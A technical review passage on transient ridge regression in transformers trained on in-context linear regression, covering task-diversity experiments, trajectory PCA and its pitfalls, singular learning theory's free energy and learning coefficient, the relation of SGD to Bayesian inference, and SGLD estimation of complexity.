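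| Training tasks | Out-of-distribution loss during training | Predictor matched at the end |
|---|---|---|
| $2^1$ to $2^3$ | never improves on its starting value | dMMSE |
| $2^4$ to $2^6$ | falls, then rises; always above the in-distribution loss | dMMSE |
| $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ | falls to the level of ridge, then rises | neither; the loss lies between the two |
| $2^{12}$ to $2^{20}$ | falls to the level of ridge and stays there | ridge |

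The main text of their paper lists the range from $2^4$ to $2^6$ as "no forgetting", but the appendix, which shows the loss curves, reports that the loss reaches a minimum and then rises. The table above follows the appendix.

The clearest cases lie between $2^7$ and $2^{11}$ tasks. When the loss on new tasks reaches its minimum, it still equals the loss on training tasks. For $M=2^8$, Panwar and colleagues also found that the loss matches that of ridge regression at every context length. On Gaussian tasks, the excess loss over ridge equals the distance from ridge's predictions, so the matching losses imply that the network makes the same predictions as ridge.

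Forgetting persisted under every change to the set-up. It occurred in networks of several sizes, at different learning rates, and with or without a learning-rate schedule, although its shape and extent varied. With $2^8$ or more tasks, larger networks forgot more, which fits the earlier finding that capacity raises the task-diversity threshold. Across problems with 3, 8 and 16 dimensions at a constant signal-to-noise ratio, the final gap to ridge increased with the dimension. Forgetting also occurred in experiments with sets of features, where the general solution is not ridge.

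They explain this by suggesting that a smooth Gaussian is simpler to learn than a long list of arbitrary vectors, and that a list of two to eight vectors is simpler still. The explanation is inconsistent, because they speculate that a list becomes less simple as it grows, but their proposed ranking treats the longest lists as simpler than those of intermediate length.

### A family of networks with nested task lists

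Carroll and colleagues studied transient ridge in more detail. They trained 24 of their two-layer, 2.65-million-parameter networks, with four attention heads per layer. The task lists were nested, with $M$ running from 1 to $2^{15}$, and one network trained on unlimited tasks. All the networks started from the same initial weights but had different training data.

Each run trains for 150,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per step, or about 154 million sequences in total. The learning rate rises linearly for the first 50,000 steps and then stays constant. The two earlier studies used a falling rate, which hindered changes late in training, and the constant rate removes that obstacle.

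At the end of training, the networks trained on up to 128 tasks behave approximately like dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more behave approximately like ridge. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks end up between the two. Their loss was still falling very slowly when training stopped, so more training might have changed their behaviour.

For $M$ between 16 and 128, the out-of-distribution loss first falls towards that of ridge and then rises to that of dMMSE. With 6 or 8 tasks it falls only part of the way, and with 182 or 256 it rises only part of the way. The networks with 16 to 128 tasks go through the full shift, which Panwar and colleagues saw only in part at their intermediate values of $M$.

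The number of tasks at which forgetting stops differs between the two studies. In the earlier one, a network trained on 2,048 tasks still moves away from ridge, but here a network trained on 362 does not. The studies also differ in architecture, noise level, batch size and schedule, and neither isolates which difference is responsible. The number of tasks alone evidently does not determine whether a network will leave ridge.

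Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller architectures, one of which had a single attention head per layer. The pattern was qualitatively the same, and the threshold rose slightly with network size. Wurgaft and colleagues separately replicated the pattern with a different transformer implementation and 32 examples per sequence. At intermediate $M$, their networks also started closer to the general predictor and later approached the memorizing one.

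### Critical times

The *critical time* is the training step with the lowest out-of-distribution loss. It is also the step when the network comes closest to ridge on new tasks, apart from sampling error in the test set. Carroll and colleagues used 512 test sequences and lightly smoothed the loss curves before locating the minimum.

| Training tasks | Critical time in steps | Behaviour at the end |
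|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | dMMSE |
| 8 | 1,860 | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | ridge |
| 724 | 39,900 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |
| unlimited | 150,000 | ridge |

Networks trained on more tasks move away from ridge regression later. The critical time, when they do so, rises by fewer than 1,000 steps between 16 and 46 tasks, then nearly triples between 46 and 64. From 16 to 128 tasks, it increases by a factor of 5.7. This gives an average exponent of about 0.84, compared with the 0.47 that Raventós and colleagues fitted to their own runs.

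The exponents are hard to compare because every turn in the range from 16 to 128 tasks happens while the learning rate is still rising. The rate is nearly six times as high at step 14,700 as at step 2,570, so a step does not represent the same amount of change at both points. The number of training sequences per task is a clearer measure. At the critical time, it is about 164,000 for the network with 16 tasks and about 118,000 for the network with 128.

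Above the threshold, the critical time no longer marks a turn towards dMMSE. Once a loss curve has levelled off, small fluctuations can determine where it reaches its minimum. The early minima at 362 to 724 tasks might also occur because the loss later rises slightly, but these networks still end near ridge.

### Joint trajectory analysis

Out-of-distribution loss measures predictions only on new tasks, and a network could in principle use something like ridge on those while already using a stored list on familiar ones. To follow the networks' behaviour on a training task, Carroll and colleagues used *joint trajectory principal component analysis*. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Here each point represents one network's predictions at one moment in training.

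The procedure starts with 512 sequences, all generated from the first task on the list. Because the lists are nested, every network with a finite list has trained on this task. At a checkpoint, or saved step of training, the network makes 16 predictions for each sequence. Together, these predictions form a row of $512\times 16=8192$ numbers.

Each run supplies 2,203 checkpoints and therefore 2,203 rows. Stacking the rows from all 24 runs gives one matrix $F$ with about 53,000 rows. After subtracting the mean of each column, PCA looks for the unit vector $v_1$ that maximizes the variance of $Fv_1$, then for the unit vector $v_2$ that does the same among all directions perpendicular to $v_1$. If $f_{M,t}$ is the row for the network with $M$ tasks at step $t$, its position on the resulting map is

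$$\gamma_M(t)=\big(f_{M,t}\cdot v_1,\; f_{M,t}\cdot v_2\big).$$

As $t$ increases, each network traces a curve, and the curves can be compared directly because all runs share the same two axes. The predictions of ridge and of each dMMSE predictor on the same 512 sequences are also points on the map. These reference points are not used to choose the axes, so the procedure does not force an axis to separate ridge from dMMSE.

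The first component closely follows the loss on the shared task. Carroll and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how far the model has developed, which need not increase at a constant rate per step. The second component corresponds to the difference between dMMSE and ridge and also follows the out-of-distribution loss. Its turning points coincide with the critical times.

On this map, networks trained on few tasks move directly to their dMMSE points. As the number of tasks $M$ increases, the paths bend further towards ridge before reaching dMMSE. Above the threshold, they go directly to ridge and stay there. The bend shows that predictions on a familiar task change too, so the shift seen in the rising out-of-distribution loss is not confined to unfamiliar inputs.

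Carroll and colleagues averaged the absolute weights that each component gives to the predictions at each position, to find where in a sequence the change occurs. The third, fourth and fifth predictions contribute most to the second component. The network makes them after seeing two, three or four complete examples, too few for the two predictors to agree. The third component depends mainly on the first two predictions, and the fourth component depends mainly on later ones.

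### How far the curves can be trusted

The first two components account for only 27.5% of the variance, so the map leaves out most of the variation among checkpoints. Two networks can occupy the same point and still make quite different predictions, and a path that passes near the ridge point may be far from ridge in the other dimensions. Carroll and colleagues also measured each network's distance from dMMSE and ridge using its full predictions, because the map alone cannot establish that a network is close to either predictor.

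A more serious difficulty is that PCA can produce smooth, bending curves from pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that moves by an independent random step each time. For a long walk of $n$ steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, its position on component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to

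$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

With $u=\pi t/n$, the first coordinate follows $\cos u$ and the second follows $\cos 2u=2\cos^2u-1$. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola that turns halfway through the walk, although nothing in the walk changes at that point. Although the walk has no destination, the first component captures about 61% of the variance, because component $k$ has a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

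PCA can also produce such shapes from data other than random walks. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a review of Maxwell Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations", explains that PCA extracts wave-like components from signals that merely change smoothly over time or space. Training runs change smoothly too, so a curve that bends towards ridge and back could be partly an artefact of PCA.

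The informal essay *the purposeful drunkard* illustrates the same mistake with simulated walks that seem purposeful. A commenter argues in reply that the opposite mistake is also possible. If a process develops in stages, the first component may act as a "developmental clock", and the turning point of the second may mark the middle of that development. The commenter had only partly proved this and advised readers to treat it with caution.

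Carroll and colleagues accept that a turning point on the map is not evidence by itself. They treat the bend as meaningful because it agrees with the out-of-distribution loss, which does not involve PCA. The bend towards ridge also grows with $M$, and the return to dMMSE disappears above the threshold, even though the same analysis covers all the runs. An artefact that depended only on the smoothness of training would probably not vary with the number of tasks in this way.

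The choice of checkpoints affects the map too. The standard set combines evenly spaced steps with logarithmically spaced ones, which are dense early in training. The logarithmic steps alone give a similar map, but the evenly spaced steps alone give a fairly different one, because slow changes late in training then count for more. The number of test sequences matters much less, since 16 give roughly the same curves as 512.

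All of this evidence comes from the networks' outputs. Panwar and colleagues recover the task vector implied by a network's predictions, which is more informative than a loss, but they treat the network as a black box. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether their networks can approximate dMMSE or ridge faithfully on all inputs. The same curves could result from one internal algorithm replacing another, a gradual change in the relative strength of two algorithms, or a gradual change in a single algorithm.

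### Does memorization ever come first?

In the runs of Carroll and colleagues, networks trained on very few tasks go straight to dMMSE and stay there, without later developing a general solution. Their out-of-distribution loss is lowest at step 0 for one task and within the first 40 steps for two or four. With one task, dMMSE does not depend on the examples, because it always predicts with the same vector.

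With many tasks, the networks approach ridge without first resembling dMMSE, the memorizing solution. No network in either study matches dMMSE and later changes to ridge, in any range of $M$.

Between these extremes, the two solutions can overlap. Panwar and colleagues found that networks trained on $2^4$ to $2^6$ tasks did better on those tasks than on new ones throughout training, including when the out-of-distribution loss was at its minimum. These networks improve on new tasks for a while, but they already make some use of details specific to their training tasks, so they do not generalize completely before they begin to memorize.

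Networks also go through a stage before they reach either solution. Carroll and colleagues describe earlier work by Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in which transformers trained on unlimited tasks first learned to predict roughly zero for every input, then began to use the context. Ridge predicts zero when it has no examples, while dMMSE starts from the average of the training tasks. Turnbull and Simon also found an early stage in kernel regression, a method that fits weights on fixed features. Their model first learns the average training task, then comes close to ridge, and finally memorizes the individual tasks.

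Learning the average extracts some information from the list, but very little when the list is long. For Gaussian tasks, the expected squared length of the average is $D/M$. With $D=8$ and $M=128$, that is about 0.06, compared with 8 for a typical task. The first stage is then almost the same as ridge with no examples, so it is not an early form of memorization.

The opposite order occurs in *grokking*, or delayed generalization, which Power and colleagues (2022) reported in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Those networks first memorized the answers in their training set and only later solved problems outside it. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the later solution used an internal algorithm for addition.

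In grokking, a network memorizes individual problems and their answers from a fixed training set, whereas in the regression experiments it can memorize only the tasks. It needs many sequences to learn them. Until it has learned them, ridge regression is useful because it makes good predictions without stored task vectors.

The late move to dMMSE in regression also differs from grokking in that it lowers the training loss. In grokking, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, the memorizing and general solutions have equal training loss and the network moves to the simpler one, so a lower training loss cannot explain the change.

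## The Bayesian theory of a trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades loss against complexity at a rate that changes as the network trains on more data. Early in training, a simple solution is favored even if it predicts less well, and accuracy matters more later. This would explain why the network first approaches ridge and then moves to dMMSE, which has lower training loss. The theory combines two ideas that are incomplete separately. The lower loss of dMMSE explains why a network would eventually move to it, but not why it approaches ridge first. Panwar and colleagues suggest a preference for simple solutions, which accounts only for the approach to ridge.

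The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same function. The theory defines complexity exactly and gives a formula for how the trade-off changes with the amount of data. However, it describes Bayesian learning, and transformers learn by gradient descent.

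### Comparing regions of weight space

A solution such as ridge corresponds to a region $U$ of weight space where the network's predictions are close to those of ridge. The region's posterior probability is proportional to its *marginal likelihood* $Z_n(U)$, the integral of $\exp(-n\ell_n(\theta))\varphi(\theta)$ over $U$. As before, $\varphi$ is the prior over weights and $\ell_n$ is the average negative log-likelihood on $n$ training sequences. The ratio $Z_n(U)/Z_n(V)$ gives the posterior odds of $U$ against another region $V$. The *free energy* of a region is $F_n(U)=-\log Z_n(U)$, so the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

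A region can have a large marginal likelihood because its best weights fit the data very well, or because many of its weights fit fairly well. A wide, shallow valley in the loss can therefore have a larger marginal likelihood than a narrow, deeper one. As $n$ grows, a poor fit reduces the exponential more, so the depth of the valley matters more. How quickly the advantage of width fades depends on the shape of the valley near its bottom.

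### The learning coefficient

Let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the expected loss $L$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the exponent $\lambda$. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, where the logarithm disappears.

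Consider a model with a single weight $w$. If the loss is $w^2$, the weights within the tolerance $\epsilon$ satisfy $|w|\le\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $V(\epsilon)=2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda=1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, they satisfy $|w|\le\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $V(\epsilon)=2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda=1/4$. At $\epsilon=0.0001$, the acceptable interval has length 0.02 for the first loss and 0.2 for the second. The second loss is flatter near its minimum, so a wider range of weights is acceptable and the coefficient is lower. Lau and colleagues also interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to describe an acceptable set of weights each time one halves an already small tolerance.

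If a model has $d$ weights and its loss curves upward in every direction, the acceptable weights fill an ellipsoid. The length of each of its $d$ axes is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{d/2}$ and the complexity is $\lambda=d/2$, half the number of weights. Statisticians call a model *regular* if it behaves like this everywhere and different weights always give different functions.

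Neural networks are not regular. For example, consider a network that computes $abx$ from an input $x$, with two weights $a$ and $b$. If the correct slope is 1, every pair with $ab=1$ has zero loss, and these solutions form a curve. Near the curve, the loss grows quadratically with distance from it, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$ instead of 1, as if the network had only one weight. $2\lambda$ is therefore often a useful effective parameter count, although it need not be a whole number. It cannot exceed the real count $d$, because a smooth loss rises no faster than quadratically near a minimum.

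The learning coefficient distinguishes between minima that curvature alone cannot tell apart. The second derivative is zero both at the minimum of $w^4$ and along a perfectly flat direction, so counting directions without curvature treats the two alike, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Lau and colleagues also prove that the learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the parameters, so rewriting a network in other coordinates does not alter its complexity.

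### Watanabe's free energy formula

The volume of good weights determines how the marginal likelihood depends on $n$. Any $\theta$ whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ has a tiny factor $\exp(-n(L(\theta)-L(\theta^*)))$ and contributes almost nothing. What remains is roughly the set of weights within $1/n$ of the minimum, whose volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Hence $Z_n(U)$ is about $e^{-n\ell_n(u)}\,n^{-\lambda}$ times a constant, where $u$ is the best solution in the region, and taking the negative logarithm gives

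$$F_n(U)\approx n\,\ell_n(u)+\lambda(u)\log n.$$

This is a heuristic derivation of the leading terms in Watanabe's formula. The one-weight models confirm the exponents, since

$$\int e^{-nw^2}dw=\sqrt{\pi}\,n^{-1/2},\qquad \int e^{-nw^4}dw\approx 1.81\,n^{-1/4}.$$

At $n=10{,}000$ the integrals are 0.018 and 0.18. Both valleys reach zero loss, but the flatter one has ten times the weight.

The full formula also includes $-(m-1)\log\log n$ and a remainder, which contains the effect of the prior and stays bounded as $n$ grows. For a regular model, the complexity term becomes $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which is a standard rule for choosing between statistical models. Watanabe's theory allows the same comparison between regions of a single model. The preferred region can change as data accumulate, and this change is called *internal model selection*.

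### The crossover between two solutions

Let $u$ be a set of weights that implements ridge and $v$ a set that implements dMMSE, with surrounding regions $U$ and $V$. Subtracting their free energies gives the posterior log-odds of ridge against dMMSE:

$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)}\approx n\big[\ell_n(v)-\ell_n(u)\big]+\big[\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)\big]\log n.$$

Suppose that dMMSE has the lower loss, by a gap $\Delta L$, and the higher complexity, by a gap $\Delta\lambda$. The log-odds are then $\Delta\lambda\log n-n\,\Delta L$. The complexity term favours ridge but grows only logarithmically, while the loss term favours dMMSE and grows in proportion to $n$. Apart from an irrelevant root near $n=1$, they balance where

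$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

With made-up gaps of $\Delta L=0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda=20$, the right-hand side is 2,000 and the crossover is near $n=19{,}800$.

| Samples $n$ | Complexity term | Loss term | Log-odds of ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 10 | +128 |
| 2,000 | 152 | 20 | +132 |
| 10,000 | 184 | 100 | +84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 212 | 400 | −188 |

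Support for ridge increases until $n=2{,}000$ and then declines. Near the crossover, each additional 1,000 samples multiplies the odds in favour of dMMSE by about 8,000, so nearly all the posterior weight shifts from ridge to dMMSE within a narrow range of $n$. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with regular models, in which the posterior narrows smoothly around a single solution.

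If the loss gap is 0.005 and the complexity gap is 30, the crossover moves to about 66,600. The ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap has tripled, but the crossover has grown by a factor of 3.4 because of the logarithm.

The losses in these formulas are negative log-likelihoods, whereas the transformers are trained to minimize squared error. With Gaussian noise, the negative log-likelihood of a label is its squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two solutions. Multiplying a gap in squared error, averaged over the $K$ positions of a sequence, by $K/(2\sigma^2)$ therefore gives the gap in negative log-likelihood per sequence. Carroll and colleagues use $K=16$ and $\sigma^2=0.125$, so the factor is 64. The learning coefficient stays the same, because multiplying the loss by a constant changes $c$ but not the exponent $\lambda$.

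If the 0.01 in the example were a gap in squared error, the gap in log-likelihood would be 0.64 and the crossover would fall to about 160 sequences. Hoogland and colleagues add that the usual transformer loss is not strictly a negative log-likelihood, since it combines predictions from overlapping contexts. When they tried a loss that is strictly a negative log-likelihood, their estimates of $\lambda$ hardly changed.

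### Few, intermediate and many tasks

Carroll and colleagues apply the log-odds formula to three ranges of $M$. When $M$ is small, they expect dMMSE to have much lower loss and lower complexity than ridge. With one task, for example, the memorizing solution multiplies every input by the same stored vector, which is far simpler than solving a regression problem inside the network. Both terms favour dMMSE at every $n$, so training should lead directly to it.

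At intermediate $M$, dMMSE is more complex than ridge because it stores the list of tasks, but it still has lower loss. The formula therefore favours ridge early in training and dMMSE later. A network should first approach ridge and then turn towards dMMSE, and it should turn later when $M$ is larger.

With many tasks, the loss gap is small and the complexity gap is large, so training ends before the crossover and the network finishes near ridge. The formula still has a crossover at every finite $M$, so a Bayesian learner would eventually memorize any finite list of tasks. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the preference for either solution is weaker, and Carroll and colleagues expect behaviour to change gradually.

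This explanation matches the training curves, but those curves, or others much like them, were known before Carroll and colleagues proposed it, so the match is not an independent test. The explanation also implies that the learning coefficient of the memorizing networks should increase with $M$ and overtake that of ridge at about the $M$ where transience begins, which is more informative to check. Their estimates show this crossing, although the coefficient then stops rising sooner than they expected.

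### Premises and objections

The explanation assumes that two regions of weights, one implementing ridge and the other dMMSE, shape training. Carroll and colleagues also consider that a cruder intermediate solution may guide training towards ridge before something else replaces it. Such a solution would be hard to study, because no training run ends there and they have no obvious way to measure its complexity.

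Another premise is that dMMSE is the more complex solution once the list of tasks is long. This is plausible because dMMSE has to store $M\times D$ numbers. However, a learning coefficient is a property of a set of weights in a particular architecture with a particular data distribution, so it can't be found by counting stored numbers, and the formulas for ridge and dMMSE do not have one on their own. Storing later tasks might also add less complexity to a network than storing earlier ones.

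The critical times suggest that something like this is needed. If each additional task raised $\lambda$ by the same amount, the complexity gap would grow at least in proportion to $M$ while the loss gap shrank, so the crossover point would grow faster than $M$. But the measured times grow more slowly than $M$ in the runs of both Raventós and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues. Either later tasks add less complexity, or training steps do not correspond to samples in the formula.

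Carroll and colleagues also assume that the lower-order terms of the two regions cancel. If they don't, the crossover can move considerably. In the example with gaps of 0.01 and 20, a constant difference of 100 between the free energies would move it to about 30,700 or 8,000, depending on which solution has the larger constant term. A difference of this size is plausible in a large network. With a standard Gaussian prior, the constant includes half the squared length of the weight vector, which can easily differ by 100 between two solutions with millions of weights.

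One might take $n$ to be the number of sequences used so far in training, which grows with each step because every batch contains new sequences. The network that Carroll and colleagues trained on 128 tasks had processed about 15 million sequences by its critical time. For the posterior to switch at that $n$, $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$ would have to be about 910,000.

The loss gap is too large for a difference in complexity to offset. After five examples, ridge still has no information about three of the eight directions, whereas dMMSE has usually identified the task. At that position alone, their squared errors differ by about 3, or 12 in log-likelihood. The complexity gap would therefore have to exceed 10 million. But $\lambda$ is at most half the network's 2.65 million parameters, or about 1.3 million.

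If each sequence counts as one sample, the leading-order formula therefore predicts the switch much earlier than it occurs in the network. Counting each sequence as a small fraction of a sample could correct this, but the fraction would be a free parameter, so the theory would no longer predict when the switch occurs. It could still predict the order of events, and Carroll and colleagues use it only in this qualitative way.

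### Two kinds of transition in a small autoencoder

The hardest premise to justify from theory is that gradient training resembles Bayesian inference. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) examines this premise in a network small enough for exact calculation. The network passes six inputs through two hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. It represents each input by an arrow in the plane, and the tips of these arrows tend to form regular polygons. The pentagon solution represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while the hexagon solution represents all six.

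The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a learning coefficient $\lambda$ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. The coefficients differ by 1.5 because, in the pentagon, small changes to the unused arrow's two weights and its bias leave the loss unchanged, and each of these three free directions lowers $\lambda$ by one half. After adding a constant term for the prior, Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at $n=601$.

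They then drew weights from the actual posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, with ten data sets for each value of $n$. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 samples. This closely matches the formula, which strictly holds only as $n$ goes to infinity. The match depends on including the constant, because the leading terms alone would put the switch near 445. For another pair of polygons, including the constant moved the predicted switch from 327 to 380.

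In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 1,000 data points. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped, and on each plateau the weights were near one of the polygons. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated learning coefficient rose. They started these runs near a polygon with high loss to make transitions easier to see, but fewer than a third of the 30 runs had one.

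SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon in their experiments, although with 1,000 data points the hexagon already has more posterior weight. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. Distance between regions or a barrier in the loss can keep a network in one region after most of the posterior weight has shifted to another.

They therefore propose the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, that if training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The converse need not hold. Most of the transitions they saw in training fit the hypothesis, and two were inconclusive because the predicted switch occurs at such a small $n$ that minor changes in the constants could remove it.

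These SGD runs also weaken the case for treating training steps as equivalent to samples. The data set had 1,000 points throughout, so the network went from simpler to more complex solutions while the number of samples, $n$, stayed the same.

### How closely gradient descent follows the posterior

Adding Gaussian noise of the right size to every gradient step makes gradient descent sample from a posterior, a method known as Langevin dynamics. The noise in ordinary SGD comes instead from the random choice of training batches. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the two methods as closer than they appear and cites a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. It notes that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD.

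Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to make the connection precise for late training. They model the weights as a particle diffusing through a porous material whose pores are the regions of low loss. In their experiments, the weights moved more slowly late in training than they would under ordinary Brownian motion. They derive a local steady state that is a *tempered* posterior, which gives the data more or less influence than Bayes' rule would. The tempering depends on how easily SGD can reach a region, which is roughly the correction that the clock problem requires. But their derivation assumes that the learning coefficient is constant nearby, an assumption that fails during a transition between two solutions.

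Another objection is that SGD may have no steady state. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) derives the distribution of the weights from the actual SGD update instead of a continuous-time approximation. At a finite learning rate $\eta$, the usual Langevin equation omits a term of order $\eta^2$, which is as large as the noise term it keeps. In one example with a single weight, the Langevin equation predicts a stable spread of values over a range of settings where real SGD diverges.

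More importantly for the theory of transient ridge, Ignashin and colleagues find that the weights never settle along nearly flat directions, where their variance keeps growing approximately in proportion to the number of steps. Measurements in vision and language models also show that the weights stay confined in some directions and drift in others. Flat directions lower the learning coefficient, so SGD departs from Langevin dynamics in just the directions that matter for complexity. Neither analysis directly covers the transformers of Carroll and colleagues, because those were trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight.

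Researchers often use the theory in a weaker way that does not require SGD to sample from a posterior over all weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the region around a single checkpoint as a Bayesian model, with a Gaussian prior that keeps the samples near the current weights. This describes the shape of the loss around a solution but does not explain why training reached it.

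The wider research strategy, as Lee and colleagues describe it, is to model the optimizer as an idealized Bayesian learner, derive predictions from that model and test them in real networks. The predictions have held up in some quite different settings. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free energy formula for reinforcement learning, in which *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces loss.

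They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left wherever the cheese was. Later it went to the top-left region but collected the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it headed straight for the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose. Results like this make it more credible that SGD often passes from simple to complex solutions, but they do not identify the mechanism, and Elliott and colleagues still call the link to SGD in transformers conjectural.

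### Shifts that lower complexity at equal loss

The leading-order formula cannot account for grokking, in which a network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one with the same training loss. When $\Delta L=0$, the log-odds in favour of the simpler solution are $\Delta\lambda\log n$, which is positive for every $n$ above 1 and increases with $n$. A Bayesian learner would therefore favour the simpler solution from the start. A solution with both lower loss and lower complexity would also be favoured at every $n$.

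*Patterning* (2026) uses the formula in this static sense, to determine which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours. A shift requires something else to change the balance, and Carroll and colleagues note that the lower-order terms could be what changes it. Suppose the simpler solution has a coefficient of $\log n$ that is lower by 2 but a constant term that is higher by 14. The posterior then favours the complex solution until $2\log n=14$, or $n\approx 1{,}100$, and the simpler one afterwards. This requires a fairly large constant, and it still ties the shift to a growing data set, whereas grokking occurs on a fixed one.

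Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, avoid the difficulty by not equating training time with sample size. In their account of small networks that learn modular addition, the learning coefficient ranks the solutions that fit the training data, and the dynamics of SGD determine when the network moves between them. They derived formulas for the coefficient in these networks, and their estimates of it during training tracked the onset of generalization. The theory can then identify the preferable solution, but the delay characteristic of grokking needs a separate explanation.

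*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes a possible mechanism for such moves. A simple case is the loss $x_1^4x_2^2$, which is zero along both coordinate axes. Away from the origin, the learning coefficient is $1/2$ on the $x_1$-axis and $1/4$ on the $x_2$-axis. A heuristic calculation shows that when the learning rate is very small, noisy gradient descent starting on the $x_1$-axis drifts to the origin, crosses to the $x_2$-axis and stays there.

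Larsson's theorems support the same tendency for a broad class of losses, although there is still no full proof that the process converges to this limit. The drift comes from noise acting on a fixed loss, with no increase in data. It runs along connected sets of weights with equal loss, so it could help explain a shift like grokking. It does not explain the move from ridge to dMMSE, because the loss falls during that move.

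## Measurements of the learning coefficient in trained transformers

Carroll and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient of their trained transformers to test whether memorizing networks become more complex than ridge at about the $M$ where transience begins. There is no practical way to calculate the coefficient exactly for a transformer, so they used Lau and colleagues' sampling method.

### Estimating complexity from perturbed weights

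The method makes random changes to the weights of a trained network and measures how much the loss rises. If most changes damage the predictions, the estimate is high. If the network has many directions in which its weights can move at little cost, the estimate is low. For trained weights $w^*$, the formula is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ sequences and the average covers weights $w$ with probability density proportional to

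$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

This is a Bayesian posterior with two adjustable settings. The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ controls the weight given to the data, and the *localization strength* $\gamma$ keeps the samples near $w^*$.

A model with one weight shows why the learning coefficient can be estimated from the average rise in loss. If the loss is $w^2$ and there is no localization, the density $\exp(-n\beta w^2)$ is a Gaussian with variance $1/(2n\beta)$, which is also the average loss. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $1/2$, the exact coefficient. The same steps for $w^4$ give $1/4$, also exact. A steeper loss of $100w^2$ still gives $1/2$, because the samples stay closer to the minimum.

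For a neural network, the result is exact only as $n$ goes to infinity. Lau and colleagues start from the free energy, which is $n\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$ to leading order. Watanabe had shown that the average of $n\ell_n(w)$ matches the free energy to that order when $\beta=1/\log n$, so subtracting $n\ell_n(w^*)$ from this average and dividing by $\log n$ gives $\lambda$.

### The sampler and its settings

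To draw the weights, Lau and colleagues use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big]+\eta_t.$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on a random batch of $m$ sequences, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\eta_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$ for each weight. The noise pushes the weights away from the solution, while the gradient and the localization term pull them back. The loss climbs at first and levels off when these effects balance. The average excludes the early steps, called the burn-in.

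Carroll and colleagues ran 8 independent chains for each network they measured. In each chain, they discarded 2,500 burn-in steps and averaged over the next 1,500, using batches of 1,024 sequences.

| Setting | Value | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n\beta$ | 30 | samples spread far from the solution | stable sampling needs tiny steps and long chains |
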